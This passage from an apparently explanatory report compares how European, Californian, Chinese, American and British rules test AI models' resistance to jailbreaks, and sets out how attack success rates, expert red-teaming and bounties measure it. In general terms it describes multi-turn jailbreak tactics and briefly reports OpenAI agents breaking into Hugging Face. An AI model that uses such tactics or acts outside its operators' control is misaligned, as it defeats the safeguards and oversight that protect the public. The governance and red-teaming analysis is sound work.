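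The capability evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the company's risk scenarios. The company must give them adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It must also give them enough engineering support to notice when refusals have made a model look less capable than it is. Testers also need time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

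Jailbreaking appears by name in two places. One is Measure 5.1, which requires signatories' safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack trains a model further to remove its refusals. In the glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so a mitigation that is not sufficiently robust cannot count as appropriate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is looser because robustness is only one of three claims that the company can rely on.

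The difference may be smaller in practice. Samwald and colleagues list monitoring and vetted access as examples of safety mitigations, and tell signatories to take into account how they release the model. A company could probably rely mainly on vetting its users, but it would have to show that the vetting works against people who lie about their identity.

The second mention is in an appendix on evaluations, which requires signatories to test how well their safeguards work, including against jailbreaking. The more the decision to release relies on those safeguards, the broader and deeper the tests must be. The release of Heron, the invented model that crossed its company's biology threshold, would depend almost entirely on refusal training and a classifier, so a few days of routine attacks would hardly be enough. A model with no dangerous knowledge of biology might need much less testing.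 Testers also have to consider whether anyone has already got round the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The last requirement is useful because a classifier that stops every known jailbreak may not stop new ones.

#### How robust is "sufficiently" robust?

The Code sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of red-teaming hours. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, which adds little precision. On its face, this is as vague as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

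Other clauses leave signatories less discretion. For each of the four listed risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for the chance that someone will circumvent the safeguards. A company has not left such a margin if its case for release depends on its classifier performing as well in public as it did in testing.

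If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code makes no exception for a company that is falling behind its competitors, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks do, in different ways. Both companies have signed the Code, so their commitment in Europe appears stricter than their own frameworks. It is unclear how much stricter, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to include competition in them.

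#### Outside evaluators

OpenAI's framework lets the company decide whether to bring in outside red-teamers. With two exceptions, the Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to testing by the company's own staff. Evaluators are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free to reach their own conclusions.

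The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or one on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible increases, and raise no materially different risk scenarios. The company must also be unaware of any difference, in the safeguards or elsewhere, that could materially increase the risk. Capability benchmarks would not reveal a weaker classifier, so for jailbreaks the exception depends on how well the company understands its own safeguards.

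A company can also go without outside evaluators if it looks for them early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These protections matter for people who look for jailbreaks because their work can be hard to distinguish from misuse.

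#### The Model Report

Signatories set out their case in a Safety and Security Model Report, which they owe to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time a model goes on the market. Several of its required contents bear on jailbreaks:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
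- every safety mitigation, its limitations, and how it meets the requirement for robustness
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from the outside evaluators

The comparison of risks may be the most informative item, because the gap between the two figures is roughly what an attacker would gain from a universal jailbreak. The second item also matters after release, because the company has to update the report if one of the conditions occurs. This clause closely resembles OpenAI's rule that it must record which events would undermine its reasoning.

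The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company can remove details from the summary that would weaken its safeguards. This is reasonable because a full account of the red team's successes would help attackers, but outsiders have to trust the office to notice a weak argument.

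The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not require a company to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version with its justification for releasing the model. People could therefore use and jailbreak a model for up to three weeks before the office receives the full report on its testing.

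### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories as of 1 August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers jailbreaks. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

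Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds every provider with a model in its scope. A provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. If Meta put a model covered by Article 55 on the European market, it would still have to document adversarial testing. It could choose its own method but would have to persuade the Commission that it was adequate.

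Signatories get a more predictable way to comply, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard would offer more, since providers that met it would be legally presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. Such a standard would also be the natural place for a jailbreak resistance test with a defined attack and a pass mark.

### California's SB 53

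California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 stems from the recommendations of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, and takes "a very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to make developers accountable.

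The text of the law appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI legislation. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches:

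- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying mitigations when a model crosses them
- reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before it deploys the model
- using third parties to assess the risk and the effectiveness of the mitigations

The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

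These duties do not set a required level of safety. The company must explain how it judges whether its mitigations are adequate, but the law does not define "adequate". It must also describe its approach to using third parties, though it could apparently comply while giving them only a small role. The requirements for the framework and the report do not mention jailbreaks, adversarial testing or robustness, so a company could comply by writing a single sentence about "effective safeguards" instead of a careful section on jailbreak resistance. Under SB 53, no state official tests the model either. In the United States, the federal government does that work through CAISI.

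#### What "comply with" changes

SB 53 still makes a large developer's own framework legally binding. A large developer that violates its framework can face civil penalties, as can one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

This gives precise promises more legal force than vague ones. If xAI's framework still contains its limit of one in 20, a prosecutor could test the model and show that it exceeded it. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise to minimize risk "sufficiently". A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a company to leave numbers out of its framework.

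Companies can also legally lower their standards. Under the law's text in AGORA, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require that anyone find the justification convincing.

#### Which jailbreaks count as catastrophic

SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or escaping its developer's or user's control.

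A jailbreak that obtains expert help with a biological weapon clearly belongs in the first group. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a power company, the attack seems to fall within the definition if the model runs unsupervised, but not if the criminal directs it closely, because the attack then has a human supervisor. The European Code doesn't have this gap, since its cyberattack category covers help for human attackers.

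The law also excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. This fits the idea of uplift, because a jailbreak that produces a page from a textbook adds little to the danger. Information available only from a rival's chatbot is not excluded if that chatbot is built on a foundation model.

### California's SB 813 and the verifiers

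SB 53 lets developers choose their own outside testers. A second law, SB 813, sets up a way to check the quality of such testers. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organizations. These organizations must have appropriate expertise and credible methods, and remain independent of the companies they assess. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organizations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

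Before the signing, ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported that the assessments would cover "safety, risk, and safeguards". Safeguards could easily include jailbreak resistance, but the standards have not been set yet, and the state will convene working groups to gather views on them. According to the bill's author, SB 813 does not require developers to publish a framework or models to reach a level of safety. Its effect on jailbreaks will depend on whether developers hire the verifiers and what the verifiers decide to test.

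A tester's independence can also depend on whether it can afford access to the model. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to a model to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A thorough attempt to jailbreak a frontier model could also require a lot of paid access, and a small nonprofit that can't afford it has to rely on the developer to provide it free. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion bill on the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

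### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An audit can go further than disclosure because someone other than the developer examines the evidence, but how much it reveals about jailbreaks depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework can confirm that the red team did its work and the right executives signed off. If the framework sets no pass mark for the safeguards, the audit could find no problems with a model that a skilled attacker can jailbreak in an hour. Annual audits also lag behind releases, since a developer may release several models between audits and change their classifiers even more often.

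### China's pass rates

China has gone further than Europe or California in setting numerical requirements for tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued jointly by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the country's standards body, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the many companies and institutes that helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation in May 2026.

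The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it supports the process of registering them. Its list of 31 risks includes incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The list includes terrorist propaganda but has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The standard therefore has a different purpose from the Western frameworks, which concentrate on a few extreme harms.

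The tests use three banks of questions:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by technical means | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

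Only the 90 per cent rate is among the main requirements. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, so they have less weight. Testers should update all three banks at least once a month. CSET's translators think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

The third bank is a sensible addition because it prevents a provider from passing by having its model refuse every sensitive subject. Its questions cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, ethnicity and health. xAI's limit had no such check on over-refusal. The two thresholds are otherwise close, since a model that refuses at least 95 per cent of forbidden questions answers at most one in 20.

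They also share a weakness, because the Chinese question banks do not have to contain any jailbreaks. The appendix specifies their size, languages, subjects and types of content, but it does not call for disguised requests, role-play, or attempts to wear the model down over several exchanges. A tester could still add such questions, since the standard defines a risk question bank as a set of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs".

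Two other clauses are more relevant to jailbreaks. Under the main requirements, a model must refuse questions that "obviously induce" illegal or harmful answers, but this wording largely excludes good jailbreaks because they are not obvious. Providers must also monitor what users type in order to prevent "malicious input attacks, such as injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks", which could cover many jailbreaks. However, the reference method for checking this is to read the provider's documents and logs, and it doesn't require anyone to test the monitoring by attacking the service.

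The State Administration for Market Regulation also defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any further processing. The 90 per cent rate therefore measures the model without its output filters, so the strength of those filters does not affect the result. The European Code is better suited to jailbreaks in this respect because it requires tests of all the safeguards on which the release depends.

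A 10% rate of bad answers may be tolerable if they are rude generalizations about people from another province, but even 0.1% could be too high if they help someone with a pathogen.

### A number, an "appropriate" standard and a duty to disclose

Suppose the red team finds a universal jailbreak for Heron a week before the planned release. Under the Chinese standard, Heron would still pass if it refused 290 of 300 plainly worded questions and met the other pass rates. The result would be easy to check and hard to dispute, but the test would not measure Heron's vulnerability to the jailbreak.

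In Europe, the company would have to decide whether its safeguards were still "sufficiently robust". If a jailbreak opened up most of a model's dangerous knowledge of biology, it would be very hard to defend the claim that they were. The company could still argue, for instance, that experts needed hundreds of hours to find the jailbreak. The AI Office would then need staff who could judge that argument. The experts who led the drafting thought in 2025 that the office had too few such staff, and they recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 people, according to the Future of Life Institute page.

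In California, the legality of releasing Heron would depend on what the company had promised. If its framework said that safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, the release would probably break the law. If it said only that senior staff would review the evidence, they could do so, approve the release and publish a summary of the results, with redactions to protect public safety. The company would then have complied with the law, even if customers and reporters objected to what they read.

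Of the three, the European wording suits jailbreaks best because it covers attacks nobody had thought of when the experts wrote it. But competent people can disagree about what it requires. A regulator could fix much of this problem by adding a pass rate under attacks of a stated strength, updating the attacks every month as the Chinese standard does with its questions, and publishing the score as California does with summaries of risk assessments.

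## What do the American and British governments test before release?

The laws described so far leave most of the testing to developers. The American and British governments also test some frontier models themselves, though in principle only when the developer agrees. Since June 2026 the main American programme has focused on how well models can hack, and most of its rules are secret. The British institute also tries to break models' safeguards, and it publishes some of its findings.

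### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials in Washington. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. In May, Trump called off signing an earlier order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation.

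The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

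The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

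Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the period as ending at the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would still be within the order's terms.

The early access makes most sense as a head start for defenders. In another clause, Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. A bank that uses those weeks to repair its systems is safer against that model even if somebody later jailbreaks it. But patching protects only against attacks on the flaws that defenders have fixed.

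Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore skip the review without breaking any rule in the order, and an agency cannot use the order to make a developer wait for approval.

#### What the trigger leaves out

The NSA bases its decision on what a model can do. Most company frameworks require stronger safeguards, and tests of them, when a model has a dangerous capability. Under the order, however, a model that crosses the threshold only qualifies for early government access. The order does not mention jailbreaks or require anyone to test safeguards. Officials could use their access to attack a model's safeguards, and the unpublished framework may require this, but the public has no way of knowing.

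The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. Heron, which crossed its company's biology threshold, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking. This is a large omission, because company frameworks depend on jailbreak resistance most heavily for biology.

The order's section on crime addresses misuse more directly, by making it a priority for the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. That would include someone who jailbreaks a model to do it, but the prosecution would come only after the attack.

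### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this to reporters but did not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then previewed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly left out.

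The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. It was probably still unpublished on 9 October, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order gives no public definition of a covered frontier model and described the choice of trusted partners as an internal process without established criteria. There is no sign that the White House has released the framework since.

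Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered in September that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so it is the kind of model the order was written for. He did not say whether government testers tried to jailbreak it.

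#### The case for secrecy

The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News, but some reasons for secrecy are clear. A test loses its value once developers can train a model on the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this point about a different government benchmark in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. A hostile government could also learn from a detailed cyber benchmark which abilities the NSA worries about most. If testers find a way past a model's safeguards, publishing it before the developer fixes the problem would help attackers.

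In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but notes that American export controls have long used published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the government's assessment methods secret. The government could do the same for AI models by publishing the types of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of the review and the possible outcomes. She also wants it to publish how many models it reviews each year and give developers a way to appeal.

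This seems the better position. Knowing that a review lasts 30 days and can end in a restricted release doesn't help a criminal jailbreak the model. The government could also disclose that it tests safeguards, and roughly how much effort its testers put in, without describing any attacks.

#### Objections from the left and right

In September, more than 25 organizations from across the political spectrum, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) quotes their claim that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce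 public trust in the government, and argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers its own AI legislation. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

According to Stan, the coalition also complains that secrecy favours the biggest companies. A developer that saw the preview can plan a release around the review, while a smaller competitor has to guess whether its model will qualify.

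The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would preserve most of the secrecy and still provide a second opinion. Hacking ability would be measured better, but the change would help with jailbreaks only if the assessors also tested safeguards.

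### How voluntary the reviews are

The reviews began before the framework was finished. During the summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before making it more widely available. De Mooy writes that the government had published no criteria or timelines by then. It also had no legal basis for the reviews, she writes, and relied on pressure on companies that probably thought resisting would be worse for them than complying. Roughly 100 organizations were on the early-access list, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She argues that the episode left basic matters undefined, including when the 30 days start and what happens when they end.

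De Mooy is a critic of the process, and her account does not establish what officials tested or whether GPT-5.6's safeguards contributed to the delay. But it suggests that a voluntary review can delay a release.

Over the same eight weeks, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Its power to do so came from other laws, not from Executive Order 14409. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry, as another way the government might compel developers. Although the review is optional, a developer deciding whether to submit its next model has to take these powers into account.

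### CAISI, the civilian tester

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, does the US government's civilian testing. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it and AISI tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published a joint report on the model's safeguards as well as its capabilities.

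CAISI has since become much less open. De Mooy reports that within days of the June order the administration told it to stop publishing assessments of models, and that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. By November, CAISI had no permanent director and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

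Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. When CAISI published its reports, outside researchers could at least look for signs of such interference.

There is still some public evidence that CAISI works on safeguards. In October it helped write guidance on responding to incidents in which AI agents act outside their operators' control. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models "and their safeguards". That confirms CAISI has tested safeguards, but doesn't show which models it tested or how well they did.

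The other example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October. The questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and the test is partly meant to show where safeguards are lacking. FedScoop reports that Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a dangerous use.

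DualChem shows which requests models refuse when nobody is pressuring them to comply. The published description does not include jailbreak attempts, so a model could do well on DualChem and still comply with a skilled attacker. The result is useful mainly as a warning that models may give some dangerous help without being jailbroken.

NIST has also drafted guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and manage it before release. NIST published the second draft in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The guidance is voluntary, so CAISI could not enforce even a final version.

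### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists as:

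- internal controls during training and deployment that track how models behave in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes problems
- an outside auditor that independently assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord covers biology and chemistry, which the June order leaves out, but it mainly addresses models that act on their own, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Baker Botts, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could reasonably decide that a control is not working if any customer can get past it with a jailbreak, but the four commitments, as the law firms describe them, do not require the auditor to try one.

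The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to appoint an outside auditor by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). How much the accord helps with jailbreak resistance will depend on those standards, which each company could again write for itself.

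The administration has been stricter about incidents. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, declared that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement specified no penalties. The duty also applies only after an incident, so it does not affect whether a company can release a model.

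### AISI in Britain

AISI is a research organization inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it depends on developers for access. Most of the companies that promised access at Bletchley were slow to provide it.

Access has improved since then. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI a version of a model that rarely refuses, unpublished details of its safeguards, and configurations with some protections switched off. This lets testers attack each layer separately. If a classifier blocks every request, testers can't see whether the model behind it would have refused, which matters if an attacker later gets past the classifier. Real attackers don't get this help, so they may find it harder to discover the same jailbreaks.

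AISI's tests cover more than the American order does. In February 2024, it published plans to examine misuse, effects on society, models that act autonomously, and safeguards. The work on misuse includes chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. For safeguards, AISI tests whether people can get around them, and it has since published principles for judging such tests.

AISI normally gives its detailed findings to the developer in private. It publishes a selection, leaving out commercial secrets and material related to national security. Some results also appear in the system cards that developers publish with their models, but the developer decides how much space to give them.

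AISI does not certify models as safe. It says the science of evaluation is too young and its own tests are not comprehensive. Against jailbreaks, a certificate would cover only the attacks that testers had thought of, and it could be out of date as soon as somebody found a new one or the developer changed a classifier. It would also let a developer point to the government's approval if the safeguards later failed. The developer remains responsible for its decision to release.

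### Access, publicity and the power to stop a release

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; up to 30 days for covered frontier models before release to trusted partners, plus CAISI's agreements | Voluntary; arranged with each developer, sometimes with safeguards switched off |
| What officials test | Cyber capability under the June order; CAISI also tests safeguards | Capabilities in several fields, and safeguards |
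| What the public learns | Framework unpublished; CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments | Selected results and some methods |
| Power to stop a release | None under the June order; the government has used export controls to shut down models | AISI has none |

The British system is better suited to finding jailbreaks. AISI has tested safeguards from the beginning, has about eight times CAISI's budget, and publishes enough for outside researchers to examine some of its methods. The NSA may have better hackers and could be doing excellent work on safeguards in secret, but outsiders can't confirm it.

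AISI's weakness is that it can't delay a release, even if its testers discover a universal jailbreak a week beforehand. They can tell the developer and may eventually publish the result. The developer has good reason to listen, since it would rather fix the problem than have the press report it, but that reason is weaker when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

American officials have more power over a release, as Anthropic's 19-day shutdown showed, but they have not published a standard for when they will use that power. A developer therefore cannot tell how robust its safeguards must be to avoid a shutdown, so the threat of one gives it little guidance on how much to spend on strengthening them.

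## How is jailbreak resistance measured, and how much is enough?

Developers cannot work toward a standard that officials keep secret, and a promise of "sufficient" safeguards is not much easier to work toward. To make such standards usable, someone has to choose a unit for measuring jailbreak resistance and the level a model must reach to be fit for release.

Testers mainly measure jailbreak resistance by running a fixed set of attack prompts, paying experts to attack the model, offering the public a reward for jailbreaks, or using a program to search for them. Results from different methods are hard to compare, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the result supports.

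### Fixed sets of attack prompts

The cheapest method is to send the model a prepared list of attack prompts and measure the share that obtain forbidden help, called the attack success rate. A person or, more often, another AI model grades the answers. Because the list stays the same, a developer can rerun it on every new version, and outsiders can compare models from different companies. Better lists separate plain requests from jailbreaks, so a reader can tell whether a model resists attacks or only declines blunt questions. Two of the four benchmarks of harmful requests in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) do this.

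An attack success rate means little unless the number of tries is also reported, because retries raise the chance of success, which is also why they weaken xAI's limit. If each independent try succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, but a tester who sends each prompt once would report 5 per cent.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose 1,000 randomly drawn attacks all fail. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent. When every attack fails, dividing three by the number of attacks gives approximately this upper bound. A hundred failures give a bound of 3 per cent,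 and it takes about 30,000 to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way. A thousand failed role-play prompts in English don't limit the success rate of coded prompts in another language, or of a method invented later. Fixed tests use attacks chosen in advance, so they understate the success of attackers who learn from each refusal.

The security company Cisco tried to measure part of this difference by comparing single prompts with whole conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), it tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations, in which the attacker reframed refused requests, adopted personas or escalated gradually. These figures for five of the models come from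 SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, which calls the attacks prompt injections, although the attacker was the user:

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
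| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts, but less safe in conversations. Both models would meet xAI's old limit of one in 20 on single prompts but exceed it in conversations. Results also depend on a model's settings. When Cisco switched on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, the attack success rate in conversations fell from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent.

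Amazon's models mostly resisted attacks better in conversations than against single prompts, so a longer exchange does not always help the attacker. The two tests probably differed in more than length, since they used different attacks. The averages also mix very different harms. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) lists hate speech, profanity and specialized advice as the types of content where single prompts most often succeeded, and getting a model to swear does not help someone build a weapon. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that models need extra protection. Still, the rankings change enough between the two tests that single-prompt scores are a poor basis for a release decision.

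*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or a fail and ignore how serious each failure is. It also argues that refusal rates should not be treated as measures of real-world harm, since halving the rate of bad answers does not necessarily halve the harm.

### Expert red-teaming

Expert testers can adapt as real attackers do. The most informative measure of their results is how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. They receive a set of forbidden questions, try any method they like, and record the hours taken. This is a form of the "success per resources" measure in OpenAI's framework.

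The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the testers' experience and access. A team that has broken similar classifiers before may need a day for what would take competent newcomers a month, so a report of "200 hours" is hard to interpret unless it also describes the testers and what they could see and do.

Failure to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose experts spend 300 hours attacking Heron and find no universal jailbreak. If such discoveries come at a constant average rate, the experts can use the shortcut of three again to say with 95 per cent confidence only that finding one takes at least 100 hours of work on average. After release, a thousand equally skilled people would together put in 100 hours in six minutes. The safeguards would last longer than that because people need time to learn how a system works, but public use soon exceeds the effort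 of any red team.

The hours also measure only the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Once the first finder posts it online, others can simply copy it.

Testers need a reason to try hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. It also warns against using testers who own shares in the developer, because finding a serious flaw may delay a profitable release.

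### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders only if they report a working jailbreak. This brings in more people, with more varied ideas, than a company could hire. The bounty can also continue after release, when new methods start to circulate.

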